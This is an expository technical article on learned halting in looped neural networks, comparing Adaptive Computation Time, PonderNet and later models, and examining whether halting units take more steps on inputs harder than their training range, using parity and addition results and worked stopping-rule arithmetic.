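# Learned halting on inputs harder than the training distribution

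## How a network learns when to stop, and what makes an input harder

Most neural networks spend the same amount of computation on every input. A classifier with fifty layers passes an easy image and a confusing one through the same fifty layers. Looped networks, also called recurrent-depth networks, apply one block of layers repeatedly, feeding the block's output back in each time. Each application of the block is a step, also called a loop, iteration or ponder step in some papers. All steps use the same weights, so a user can change the number of steps after training without adding anything to the network.

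Learned halting means training a network to set the number of steps it runs on each input. Researchers add a halting unit, a small learned component that reads the network's state after each step and outputs a signal to stop or continue. Most work on learned halting aims to save computation on easy inputs. It is less settled how the network behaves on an input that needs more steps than any training example did. The halting unit would then have to let the network run for longer than training ever required.

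### Raising the number of steps by hand

The main reason to expect extra steps to help on harder inputs is an experiment in which people, rather than the network, chose the number of steps. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained looped networks on small problems with a fixed number of steps, then tested them on larger problems with more steps. One task was prefix sums, where the network reads a string of bits and outputs, for each position, whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. The networks were trained only on 32-bit strings. With 9 to 11 steps, they solved between 25% and 35% of 40-bit strings. With more steps at test time and no retraining, they could solve more than 90%. Ordinary networks with 132 to 528 separate layers also fitted the 32-bit strings, but none solved more than 53% of the 40-bit ones, so depth alone does not explain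 the gain.

Results on mazes were similar. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 steps solved about half of a set of 13 × 13 mazes, and five more steps raised that to over 70% in the better cases. The gains on chess puzzles were modest. On problems of the training size, extra steps lowered accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point.

The experimenters increased the number of steps in advance, and a simple automatic rule then chose the output from the step at which the network was most confident. The paper ends with the question of whether a network could learn when to stop, partly because extra steps can undo a right answer, a failure known as overthinking. To work without a person setting the number of steps, a network has to raise that number itself when it gets a larger problem.

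### Adaptive Computation Time

Graves (2016) had proposed a mechanism for learned step counts five years earlier, in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*. After each step, a halting unit outputs a value between 0 and 1. Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) adds up these values and stops at the first step where the sum reaches 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01 in his experiments, so a network could stop after one step if its first halting value was at least 0.99.

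The output is a weighted average of the outputs from all the steps taken. Each step before the last is weighted by its halting value, and the last step is weighted by the remainder R, which brings the total to 1. Suppose the halting values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. After three steps the sum is 0.9, below the 0.99 needed to stop, so the network takes a fourth. The weights are then 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the third step contributes most to the output, although the network produces that output only after the fourth step.

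Graves argued that without a penalty on computation time, a network of this kind will tend to run each input for as long as it can. He therefore added a ponder cost, τ(N + R), to the training loss, where N is the number of steps and τ is a weight set by hand. N changes only in whole steps, so it provides no gradient, and the penalty affects training only through R. Training raises the halting values of the earlier steps, which shrinks R until the sum of the halting values crosses the threshold one step sooner. Graves found the resulting behaviour quite sensitive to τ. He also capped the number of steps at 100 for most tasks, and the trained networks settled far below that limit.

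Averaging outputs assumes that a blend of two states has properties between those of the two. Graves expected this assumption to matter less as training concentrated the weight on a single step.

### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, kept the halting unit and changed the meaning of its output. In PonderNet the value λₙ is a halting probability: the probability of stopping at step n given that the network has not stopped before. To stop at step n the network must first get past every earlier step, so the probability of stopping exactly there is

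pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁).

These probabilities form the halting distribution. Since the code has to stop eventually, the last permitted step can take all the remaining probability.

The training loss has two terms:

L = Σ pₙ · loss(ŷₙ) + β · KL(p ‖ geometric prior).

The first term is the expected loss. PonderNet makes a separate prediction ŷₙ at every step, scores each one against the right answer, and weights each score by the probability of stopping there. If the predictions on some example become right only at the third step, the loss falls when probability moves from the first two steps to later ones. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It pulls the halting distribution towards a geometric prior, which has the same probability λₚ of stopping at every step. If the number of steps is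 unlimited, the prior's mean is 1/λₚ, so λₚ = 0.1 corresponds to ten steps. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) used a prior with a nominal mean of four steps but cut it off at eight, which lowered the actual mean to about three.

Graves had considered the same formula for pₙ but did not adopt it. When he penalized networks for their expected number of steps under it, they learned to set the first halting value just below the threshold, keep the next ones at zero, and stop the run with a high value at the end. This put nearly all the probability on step 1, which kept the penalty low, but the final state was so large in magnitude that it still dominated the average. PonderNet scores each prediction separately instead of averaging the states, so a large late state cannot make up for a wrong first answer. Banino and colleagues reported that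 PonderNet, unlike ACT, stayed accurate on parity problems larger than its training examples and took more steps on them.

Later models vary the prior. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the Ouro language models, which run up to four steps and have a PonderNet-style halting unit. They chose a uniform prior because a geometric one favours early stopping whatever the input. They argue that some regularisation is necessary because later steps usually have lower loss. Without it, halting probability shifts towards those steps, which then receive more of the training signal, so their loss falls further and the distribution collapses onto the last step.

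Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) point out in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* that in all such training, the halting distribution determines how strongly each step's prediction counts, and also selects a step at test time. A badly placed distribution can therefore damage the computation as well as the choice of when to stop it. The ACT and PonderNet losses score only training examples. They do not determine which features of the state the halting unit learns to track, and its output on a harder input depends on those features.

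### From halting probabilities to one chosen step

A halting distribution spreads probability over several steps, and a network at test time has to answer at one of them. The stopping rule makes that choice. Take halting probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, the same numbers as in the ACT example, and read them in PonderNet's way:

| Step | Halting probability λₙ | Probability of getting this far | Probability of stopping here, pₙ | Running total |
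|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.432 | 0.712 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 1 |

After each step, PonderNet stops at random with probability λₙ, so on this input it would stop at step 3 in about 43% of runs and at step 1 in 10%. Zhu and colleagues avoid the randomness by stopping at the first step where the cumulative stopping probability reaches a set threshold. A threshold of 0.2 stops at step 2, and a threshold of 0.5 stops at step 3. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) uses the most likely step, which is again step 3. None of these rules stops at the distribution's average, which is 2.9 steps.

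The gap between the average and the chosen step can be large. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token (a word or piece of a word) whose distribution averages 3.7 steps out of a possible eight. Because 18% of the probability is on the last step, the model runs all eight steps under a 90% threshold. Trained models behaved similarly. In a 370-million-parameter language model, the halting unit predicted 3.74 steps on average, but the model ran 7.76 under the threshold rule.

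Wu and colleagues trace this to the training loss. Like ACT, these models learned from an average of the states at all steps, so training never scored the single state at which a threshold rule stops. Predicting from that state instead of the average made predictions worse by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, close to the 0.24 gap between their smallest and largest models. Scoring every step separately, as PonderNet does, fixed this only when they also gave the prior a strong weight.

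Other rules need no halting unit. Popescu and colleagues list a fixed number of steps for every input, rules that stop once the prediction is confident enough, and rules that stop once successive predictions or states have nearly ceased to change. All but the fixed rule need a threshold, and how an experimenter sets it can decide which method looks better. In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, Pagadala (2026) compared Ouro's halting unit with a separately trained predictor of whether the answer would still change. Each could lose at most one percentage point of accuracy compared with running all four steps. Ouro's unit saved more steps when the threshold only had to meet that limit on the selection data, but the separate predictor saved more when a statistical upper bound on the accuracy loss also had to meet it. Pagadala also notes that Ouro's released code computes all four steps and then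 picks which one to read, so a chosen step of two does not always mean that the computation ended there.

### What makes an input harder

For halting, difficulty means the number of sequential steps a solution needs, where each step depends on an earlier result, rather than the total amount of work. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares a batch of easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard puzzle that takes the same total computation. Many blanks in the easy puzzles can be filled independently, so adding processors finishes the batch sooner. Adding processors doesn't help with the hard puzzle, because each blank depends on others. The paper calls a problem parallel if a circuit of manageable width can solve it with a depth that grows far more slowly than the input, and inherently serial otherwise. This classification describes the worst case, so some instances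 of a serial problem can still have shortcuts.

The number of steps also depends on how much the block can do in one step. A program that scans a 40-bit string one bit at a time needs 40 steps to compute its prefix sums. In an example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, a network finished a string of that length in 11 steps, settling the early bits before the later ones, so it must have handled several bits per step. A parallel algorithm that combines ever larger segments would need about six rounds. An input therefore has no single correct number of steps. Experiments can usually show only that one input needs more steps than another for the same block and the same method.

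Even within the training range, learned step counts match difficulty only loosely. Graves trained ACT networks to evaluate chains of one to ten logic gates. The number of steps rose gradually from five gates to ten, but some networks took more than ten steps for a single gate. He suggested that these networks had learned one method for short chains and another for long ones.

Input length is the usual stand-in for difficulty, but it can be misleading. *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a long run of the letter "a", which is trivial, with a short logic puzzle that needs many inferences. In its route-finding example, two graphs can have a similar number of nodes while one has a much larger diameter, so that its routes take more steps to trace. Some experiments vary difficulty while keeping length fixed. Graves's parity vectors always have 64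 entries, and only the number of non-zero entries varies. In many popular tasks, however, length and difficulty rise together. In binary addition a longer input needs more steps, and Kuo and colleagues attribute much of the instability they found on longer inputs to this correlation between length and step count in training.

Low accuracy does not measure difficulty either. When Graves ran ACT on the raw text of Wikipedia, the network had high prediction error on the digits of identification numbers but spent no additional steps on them, and no amount of computation can predict a random digit. Chess puzzle ratings reflect how often human players fail, and Schwarzschild and colleagues concede that such ratings may be a weak guide to the computation a puzzle requires. Difficulty also has to be defined separately from accuracy because, if "hard" meant only "the network gets it wrong", no experiment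 could show a network succeeding on hard inputs by running longer.

Samiei and colleagues formally define what it means for a test input's complexity to lie outside the training distribution. They measure the complexity of a solution y to an input x by K(y | x), the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. A test input is out of distribution in this computational sense when its K(y | x) exceeds the largest value among the training examples. In a second sense, an input is out of distribution when its own shortest description is longer than that of any training input, as can happen with a crowded scene when the training scenes are simple. Nobody can compute these quantities in general, so in practice they use proxies such as the number of reasoning steps, which in a school arithmetic problem can be the number of operations.

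For halting, the proxy is a better definition of complexity than K(y | x), which measures a program's length and not its running time. A short program can run for a very long time. When the answer is yes or no, K(y | x) also barely differs between inputs, because a program that prints "odd" is as short for a million bits as for three. A larger parity problem would therefore hardly ever count as more complex, even though a network that works through the bits in order needs more steps.

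### Training range and two kinds of extrapolation

The training range is the range of difficulty that the training examples cover. Kuo and colleagues, for instance, trained on binary additions of fewer than 20 digits and tested on additions of 20 to 60 digits. Step extrapolation means that the network halts after more steps on inputs beyond the training range than on inputs within it. Answer extrapolation, which is measured separately, means that the network stays accurate on inputs beyond it.

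A network can answer harder inputs correctly without learning to run longer on them, and the reverse can also happen. The prefix-sum networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues showed answer extrapolation, but a person set the larger step budget, so the result is not evidence that a halting unit would have run the network that long. A network that usually runs more steps than it needs might also solve somewhat harder inputs without running longer. Conversely, a halting unit may fail to signal a stop whenever the network's state is unfamiliar, so that the network runs to the step limit and still answers wrongly. Kuo and colleagues report two measures of accuracy to separate these abilities. Accuracy at the best step for each input, which requires knowing the true answer, shows whether a right answer appeared at any step they checked. Accuracy at the step the stopping rule picks shows how often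 a user would have received a right answer.

Step extrapolation also depends on the stopping rule. Suppose the input in the table above lies within the training range, and a harder one produces halting probabilities of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The running totals for the harder input are then 0.10, 0.235, 0.388, 0.755 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the network stops at step 4 instead of step 3, and the most likely stopping step changes in the same way. With a threshold of 0.2, the network stops at step 2 on both inputs, even though its halting unit responded to the harder one.

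## What can keep the step count from growing

A network may take no more steps on a harder input than on an easier one because its code limits the number of steps, because training rewarded short runs, or because the halting behaviour it learned on easier inputs does not generalize to harder ones. The remedy depends on the cause. An engineer can raise a limit in the code without retraining the network, but this has no effect if the halting unit would have ended the run before the old limit.

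### Limits in the code

The simplest limit is a maximum number of passes through the loop. Banino and colleagues let PonderNet use any constant as this maximum at test time, or no maximum at all. Their parity networks had a limit of 20 steps and usually stopped long before reaching it.

In other designs, the network's parts limit the step count. If a network chooses its depth with an output layer that has one score for each depth from 1 to D, it cannot choose depth D + 1, however hard the input is, without a larger layer and more training. A halting unit that reads the state and outputs a stop signal doesn't have this limit, because it can do so at any step. *UpLoop* (2026), a method for turning an ordinary language model into a looped one, has a similar limit unrelated to halting. Each pass has its own gates, which control what it writes into the state. A model trained with three passes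 has no gates for a fourth, so the experimenters reused those of the third.

The Ouro language models fall between these designs. Their halting unit reads the state after each step, but Zhu and colleagues define the halting distribution only over steps 1 to 4. The fourth step takes all the remaining probability, as *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) also describes, so the running total reaches 1 there and every threshold rule stops by then. If the halting probability were 0.01 at each of the first three steps, 97% of the probability would fall on step 4 without any sign that the answer was ready. Pretraining began with eight steps, and Zhu and colleagues cut them to four because the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated, not because they estimated that hard questions need only four.

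Three puzzle-solving models have a limit of 16 steps. The first is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang, Li and colleagues tested on Sudoku, mazes and the abstract grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). Each HRM step, called a segment, contains several rounds of a fast module and a slow one. After each step, the halting unit estimates the values of stopping and continuing. The target for stopping is 1 if the current answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise, and the target for continuing is normally the larger of the two estimates at the next step. HRM stops when stopping has the higher estimated value or when it reaches the limit, which *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) gives as 16 segments. In training, a random minimum number of steps sometimes makes it continue when it would otherwise stop.

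*Less is More* (Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which does similar work with a single, smaller network. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (Baek, Jo and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM, which adds learned random noise to the state so that repeated runs on one puzzle can reach different answers.

In HRM and TRM, the halting unit matters mainly during training, where stopping on a solved puzzle makes room for a new one. *Less is More* reports that HRM's halting method used fewer than two of the 16 steps per example on average during training on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles. Fewer than one example in 15 can therefore have run to step 16, so the halting unit learned mostly from early states.

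At test time, HRM's original code does not use the halting unit and runs every puzzle to the step limit, so all the puzzles in a batch finish together. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), a critique of HRM, changed the code so that the unit could also stop test runs. TRM does not use its halting unit at test time either, according to *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026), and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) follows the same practice. GRAM can halt at test time, but Baek and colleagues switched halting off when they compared models at equal numbers of steps. The usual test scores of these models therefore come from runs of a fixed length and provide little information about their halting units.

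Several of these experiments ran models past their training limits. In the table, the puzzle results come from Baek and colleagues and the Ouro results from Zhu and colleagues.

| Model and test | Training limit | Steps at test | Score at the training limit (%) | Score beyond it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, Sudoku-Extreme | 16 | 320 | 56.8 | 65.4 |
| TRM, Sudoku-Extreme | 16 | 320 | 83.6 | 92.1 |
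| GRAM, one run per puzzle, Sudoku-Extreme | 16 | 32 | 86.6 | 90.7 |
| UpLoop, average over tasks | 3 | 4 | 58.07 | 58.55 |
| Ouro 1.4B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 4 | 8 | 67.45 | 64.49 |
| Ouro 2.6B tuned for reasoning, OlympiadBench | 4 | 8 | 76.44 | 39.26 |

The limit had kept the Sudoku models from taking useful steps, although extra steps had diminishing returns. TRM gained 3 points from its first 16 extra steps and another 5.5 from the next 288. Wang and colleagues had already reported that an HRM trained with a limit of 8 steps became more accurate on Sudoku when the limit was raised to 16. Extra steps helped little on ARC-AGI, which they attributed to its solutions needing only a few transformations. A fourth pass brought UpLoop's average score close to the 58.70 of a model trained with four passes from the start, but the extra pass did not help on every task.

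Ouro mostly lost accuracy when run for more steps than in training. The 1.4-billion-parameter reasoning version did slightly better on OlympiadBench at step 5 than at step 4, then declined. But Zhu and colleagues also report that the models' safety improved with more steps, even beyond the fourth. Running fewer steps than in training can fail too. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* describes Nanbeige-4.2-3B, a looped model built for two steps, which produced degenerate text when stopped after one.

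The results in the table are not evidence of step extrapolation, because people set the number of steps. The Sudoku test puzzles also come from the same collection as the training puzzles, so they are not a harder group. When Wang and colleagues recorded step counts with halting switched on, HRM's average stayed low and stable as they raised the step limit. This means the limit was not what kept most runs short on puzzles of familiar difficulty.

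### Costs and priors in the training loss

Without a limit in the code, the length of a run depends on what the halting unit learned. Training often encourages short runs, for example through ACT's ponder cost or PonderNet's geometric prior. These terms apply only during training, so running 40 steps on a new input carries no penalty.

Even on familiar inputs, a prior does not fully determine the step count. When Banino and colleagues gave PonderNet a prior with a mean of ten steps on parity, the networks settled at about three. The prior had a weight of only 0.01 in the loss, so prediction errors could easily outweigh it. But when the prior favored short runs strongly enough, with a mean of roughly one step, PonderNet could not solve the task.

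The pressure to take fewer steps can also change the computation that a network learns and then uses on harder inputs. Graves's parity networks with a low ponder cost varied widely in how many steps they took, which he took as a sign that many correct solutions exist with different running times. He speculated that a higher cost makes a network find the parity of larger chunks of the input at each step and then combine the results. If so, its step count would also rise more slowly as the input grows.

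A penalty on each step also rewards a network for stopping as soon as its answer is right, which removes the spare steps that might otherwise help it solve a somewhat harder input.

HRM's loss does not penalize extra steps. Stopping on a correct answer earns a reward of 1 whether the model stops now or ten steps later, as long as the answer is still correct. Its low average step count therefore has some other cause, and a low average in another model does not prove that its loss penalizes long runs.

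Ouro's training includes a less obvious pressure to stop. After pretraining, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the halting unit, using the fall in prediction loss from one step to the next. If the loss falls by I, the target probability of continuing is

w = σ(50 × (I − 0.005)),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A fall of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, and no fall gives 0.44. The target considers only the latest step, so it cannot reward a step that prepares for a later improvement. On a problem such as parity, a network's prediction might stay at chance until it has processed the last bit. The loss would then be flat throughout the wait, and the halting unit's target would be to stop with probability 0.56 at each step. A unit that matched this target would get through three such steps only about 8% of the time. A different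 training loss can avoid the problem, but raising the step limit cannot.

### Three rules that fit the same training data

Even when the code allows long runs and the loss does not discourage them, the training examples may fail to determine what the halting unit should do on harder inputs. Imagine a network that learns to add binary numbers of 1 to 20 digits. Suppose its block adds one column of digits per step, starting from the right, so that a sum of n digits takes n steps, and suppose that further steps leave a finished answer unchanged. At least three different rules would then give the right answer on every training example:

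| What the halting unit responds to | Steps on 5 digits | Steps on 20 digits | Steps on 40 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps taken so far | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Length of the input | 5 | 20 | 40, if the rule extends correctly |
| Whether the answer is finished | 5 | 20 | 40, if the signal stays reliable |

The step-counting rule stops halfway through a 40-digit sum. It cannot produce step extrapolation, but the network could still answer longer inputs correctly if its block worked faster than the training examples required. A block that added two columns per step would finish 40 digits in 20 steps, so the network would show answer extrapolation without taking more steps.

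A penalty per step would discourage the counting rule, which wastes 15 steps on a five-digit sum. It would not rule out a mixed rule, such as stopping when the answer is finished or at step 20, whichever comes first. On every training example, this mixed rule takes as many steps as a rule that only checks whether the answer is finished. No loss computed from step counts and answers on those examples can distinguish the two, so which one the network adopts depends on which is easier to learn.

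The length rule works on 40-digit sums only if the network's representation of length still distinguishes 40 digits from 20, although the network has never seen positions 21 to 40. The relation between length and step count must also continue in the same way beyond the training range. A network that had memorized a separate step count for each length would have no step count stored for 40. Finally, length has to be the right guide to difficulty. Suppose the block instead adds all the columns at once and then passes carries along one position per step. A length rule would give every 40-digit sum the same number of steps, although a sum with no carries is finished after one step and a sum with a long chain of carries can take about 40.

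Kuo and colleagues trained looped networks on addition with as many steps as the input had digits, in effect setting a length rule by hand. This sensible step count was not enough to make the computation reliable, since the best runs stayed accurate on much longer inputs but others collapsed just beyond the training range. The standard deviation between runs on longer inputs was 0.122, compared with 0.009 for an ordinary three-layer network, although the ordinary networks were consistently poor on those inputs.

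A rule that detects a finished answer works only if the state contains a sign of completion, such as a marker that has reached the leftmost column. The sign has to look the same when a computation finishes after 40 steps as when one finishes after 20, and nothing resembling it can appear in the first 39 steps of the longer one. This is the only one of the three rules that doesn't require knowing in advance how long the computation will take.

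HRM, TRM and GRAM train their halting units to do something close to this, since the target for stopping is whether the answer is right. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* describes HRM's halting value as an approximation of the expected quality of the current solution. The approach suits Sudoku because anyone can check a completed grid against the rules. A parity network, however, can output "odd" whether it has read all the bits or half of them, so any sign that it has finished has to be elsewhere in its state.

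Even with a target based on correctness, the halting unit may not learn to check the answer. It could instead learn that puzzles with many given digits are usually solved by step 2, which would fit much of the training data but fail on harder puzzles. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* shows examples of puzzles that TRM solves quickly, solves after a delay or never solves. A halting unit that relies on how easy a puzzle looks is most likely to go wrong on the delayed ones, where it has to let the network run through many steps of wrong answers.

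### How a small halting probability limits a run

Even a halting unit that does detect finished answers can stop too early if it has a small chance of a false alarm at every step. The calculation below is this reference's own arithmetic and describes an imagined network. It assumes that:

- the halting probability is 0.01 at every step before the answer is ready, which the calculation calls a waiting step;
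- it jumps to 0.9 at the first step with the right answer;
- further steps leave a right answer unchanged;
- the code sets no step limit.

PonderNet samples whether to halt at each step. If the halting probability is 0.01 at each waiting step, the network gets through w waiting steps with probability 0.99ʷ. It therefore reaches the answer in 82% of runs on an input that needs 20 waiting steps, the most in training, but in 37% of runs on one that needs 100, even though its halting unit behaves the same way on both.

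A cumulative threshold replaces chance with a fixed cut-off. After n waiting steps the running total is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so a threshold q stops the network at the first n for which

n ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(0.99).

For q = 0.2 this is step 23, and for q = 0.5 it is step 69. With the lower threshold, the network answers every input in the training range correctly, since the total is only 0.18 after 20 waiting steps, but it stops at step 23 with an unfinished answer on every input with more than 22 waiting steps. Testing only on the training range would show no difference between the two thresholds.

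ACT adds up the halting values and stops when the sum reaches 1 − ε. If each value is 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the run ends at step 99 even if the answer is not ready. The output deteriorates well before that point because it is a weighted average over all the steps taken. If the halting value is 0.01 for 40 steps and 0.9 at step 41, when the answer is ready, the network stops at the right step, but 40% of the output's weight is on unfinished states.

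Picking the most likely stopping step works for far longer waits. The probability of stopping at a given waiting step is 0.01 at step 1 and shrinks slowly after that. If the answer becomes ready after w waiting steps, the probability of stopping at that point is 0.9 × 0.99ʷ, which stays above 0.01 for up to 447 waiting steps. At 448, step 1 becomes the most likely step, so the rule picks it instead of the step where the answer is ready.

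| Stopping rule | 20 waiting steps | 40 waiting steps | 100 waiting steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | reaches the answer in 82% of runs | 67% | 37% |
| Cumulative threshold of 0.2 | reaches the answer | stops at step 23 | stops at step 23 |
| Cumulative threshold of 0.5 | reaches the answer | reaches the answer | stops at step 69 |
| ACT | reaches it, with 20% of the weight on unfinished states | reaches it, with 40% on unfinished states | stops at step 99 |
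| Most likely step | reaches the answer | reaches the answer | reaches the answer |

The most-likely-step rule can't select a step until the remaining probability is smaller than the largest probability so far, which would take 459 steps if no answer ever came. The rule also doesn't protect against a step limit in the code. If the code stops at step 30 and gives that step all the remaining probability, as Ouro's does at step 4, then step 30 receives about 75% of the total probability and becomes the most likely step, whether or not the answer is ready.

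Training would lower the halting probability during the wait below 0.01 if early stops raised the loss enough, but how much they raise it depends on the length of the waits in the training examples. With five waiting steps, a halting probability of 0.01 per step puts only about 5% of the loss's weight on unfinished answers. PonderNet's prior also works against a lower probability, since Banino and colleagues chose it partly to keep some probability on every possible number of steps. A lower halting probability would make runs longer, but early stops would still become more common as the wait grew. A network that gets through 20 waiting steps in 95% of runs would get through 100 in only 77%.

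The assumption of a constant halting probability is the one most likely to fail in a real network. Beyond step 20, the halting unit receives states that training may never have produced. Its output could rise, ending runs sooner than calculated here, or fall towards zero, letting the network continue after its answer is ready.

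## Parity and addition: reported step counts beyond the training range

Parity and addition are convenient tasks for testing how a halting unit responds to states absent from training. A program can generate correctly labeled examples of any size, so an experimenter can train a network on small problems and test it on larger ones. A test of step extrapolation also needs two step counts from the same trained network, one on inputs within its training range and one on inputs beyond it. The best-known parity result, from PonderNet, includes only the count for inputs beyond the training range.

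### Parity within the training range

Graves gave each network a vector with 64 entries. Between 1 and 64 of them were 1 or −1, the rest were 0, and the network had to decide whether the number of ones was odd. The network received the whole vector at once, which makes parity harder than when a recurrent network receives the bits one at a time and only has to flip a stored bit at each 1. Without ACT, the network made a single pass through one hidden layer of 128 units and was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a time penalty τ of 0.03 or lower, the mean error was below 5%.

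Graves trained 20 networks for each value of the penalty τ and measured their step counts at each level of difficulty, defined as the number of non-zero entries in the vector. With a high penalty, the step count stayed roughly flat and the error rate climbed as the vectors got harder. With an intermediate penalty, the step count appeared to rise linearly with difficulty, and lower penalties generally made the rise steeper. Some networks with the lowest penalties took far more steps once a vector had more than about 32 non-zero entries, which suggested to him that they had learned an inefficient method. Even the best networks made somewhat more errors on harder vectors.

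All of these measurements lie within the training range, since the vectors have 64 entries and training covered those with 1 to 64 non-zero entries. The experiment shows that ACT can learn to take more steps on the harder inputs among those it trains on. It does not test how many steps ACT would take on inputs harder than those.

Networks can solve parity without taking more steps on harder vectors. *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto, 2018) compares ACT with Repeat-RNN, a network that takes the same number of steps on every input and answers from its last state. Repeat-RNN solved the 64-entry task (defined as reaching 98% accuracy) with two steps per vector, after 22,000 training updates. The ACT network that learned fastest needed 53,000 updates and averaged 1.81 steps per vector. Repeat-RNN must have handled many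 entries in each step, so high accuracy on hard parity problems does not show that a network took more steps on them.

### PonderNet's extrapolation test

Banino and colleagues first repeated the 64-entry task, with the same range of difficulty in training and testing. For the extrapolation test, they lengthened the vectors to 96 entries, trained on those with 1 to 48 non-zero entries, and tested on those with 49 to 96. Over ten random seeds, PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate on the harder vectors and took about five steps, while ACT's accuracy stayed at chance.

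The description of the test confused some readers. One asked on Stack Exchange, in *how is the extrapolation variant of the parity problem defined*, whether the vectors grew longer between training and testing, then emailed the PonderNet team and posted the reply. As far as the person answering could recall, every vector had 96 entries and only the number of non-zero ones changed. On that account, the training vectors could have non-zero values at any of the 96 positions, so training adjusted the weights for all of them. If positions 49 to 96 had been used only at test time, the network would have read them through untrained weights. The test therefore used harder inputs of the same length, which avoids the usual confusion between difficulty and length.

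Banino and colleagues point out that five steps is almost twice the number PonderNet took in their first experiment, and they read the increase as adaptation to a more complex task. But the two step counts come from different networks:

| | First experiment | Extrapolation test |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in each vector | 64 | 96 |
| Non-zero entries in training | 1 to 64 | 1 to 48 |
| Non-zero entries in testing | 1 to 64 | 49 to 96 |
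| Steps in testing | about 3 | about 5 |
| Steps of the same networks on 1 to 48 non-zero entries | not reported separately | not reported |

The published results don't include the step count of the 96-entry networks on vectors from their own training range, so they don't show whether these networks take more steps on harder vectors. A network might take five steps on every vector, easy or hard, or even six on the easy ones and five on the hard ones. Its accuracy would then extrapolate to harder vectors without any increase in steps. The published step count is also an average over the whole test range. A breakdown by number of non-zero entries would have helped, since a network that adapts to difficulty should take more steps on 96 non-zero entries than on 49.

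According to the paper's appendix on parity, the experimenters drew ten values of the prior's parameter λₚ at random between 0 and 1, but the appendix does not identify the value behind the extrapolation result. The average that settled at roughly three steps came from 64-entry networks with λₚ = 0.1. If the 96-entry networks had a different prior, that could also account for some of the difference in steps.

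The comparison with ACT has a similar gap, because no accuracy is reported for the 96-entry ACT networks on vectors with 1 to 48 non-zero entries. ACT had solved the 64-entry task only for a few values of τ, and its accuracy at those values varied greatly between seeds. The 96-entry networks may have learned the smaller problems and failed to extend the method to larger ones, or they may never have learned the task.

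If the two sets of networks are nevertheless comparable, the step count rose by about two thirds while the average number of non-zero entries more than doubled, from 32.5 in the first test to 72.5 in the second. Each step would have handled about 11 non-zero entries in the first test and 14 or 15 in the second. The networks would then have handled some of the extra difficulty by doing more work per step instead of taking more steps.

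The evidence that answers extrapolate is much better. Average accuracy was close to 100% on inputs with 49 to 96 non-zero entries, so frequent failures on the hardest inputs are unlikely, and the result held across ten seeds.

### Looking for a second measurement

Public reimplementations of PonderNet do not report the missing step count. PonderBayes, an unpublished project from 2022, has an extrapolation mode for parity, but its README gives no results. *PonderNet Parity Task Experiment*, an annotated implementation for learners, uses a short vector because training on longer ones takes a long time.

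The parity experiments in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* compared shorter and longer inputs within the same looped networks. On longer bit strings, the networks' answers stayed uncertain for more steps, and the winning answer's lead over the other grew more slowly. So the state of a parity network can carry information about difficulty that a halting unit could use. These networks could take at most six steps, and training examples were balanced across bit lengths, so the result is a useful check on the mechanism but weak evidence about much longer inputs.

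A harder task related to parity has given a clearer result. Parity requires a network to track two states, odd and even. *PAR* (2026) includes a task based on the 120 possible orders of five objects, where each swap in a sequence changes the order. The networks trained on sequences of up to 32 swaps and were then tested on sequences of 512. They answered 93.2% correctly when the experimenters set the number of steps equal to the number of swaps, and 92.9% correctly when a learned signal with no access to the sequence length determined when to stop.

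Those accuracies imply that the networks must usually have stopped close to step 512. In these networks, a correct answer lasts only a few steps after the computation finishes, so a stopping rule that was often early or late by more than that could not have matched the accuracy of stopping at the known step count. This is strong evidence of step extrapolation over a sixteenfold increase in length.

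Results across six seeds had a spread of 16.2 points. Five runs at about 99.5% and one at about 60% would produce that mean and spread. When the experimenters supplied the right number of steps, the spread was almost the same, at 16.3 points. The failures therefore came mainly from the computation itself rather than the learned stopping rule.

### Addition within the training range

Addition allows a closer look at the steps because people work out the digits in a known order. In Graves's version, a network read up to five numbers of one to five digits each and output the running total after each number from the second onwards. The network received each number as a single block of 50 values, ten per digit, so it had to decode all the digits during the steps it took on that block.

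ACT solved the addition task at every penalty Graves tried. For most networks, the step count rose roughly linearly with the number of digits. At the highest penalties the slope was close to one step per digit, which he expected of an efficient method for long addition. He set the limit at 20 steps because some networks ran for very long early in training.

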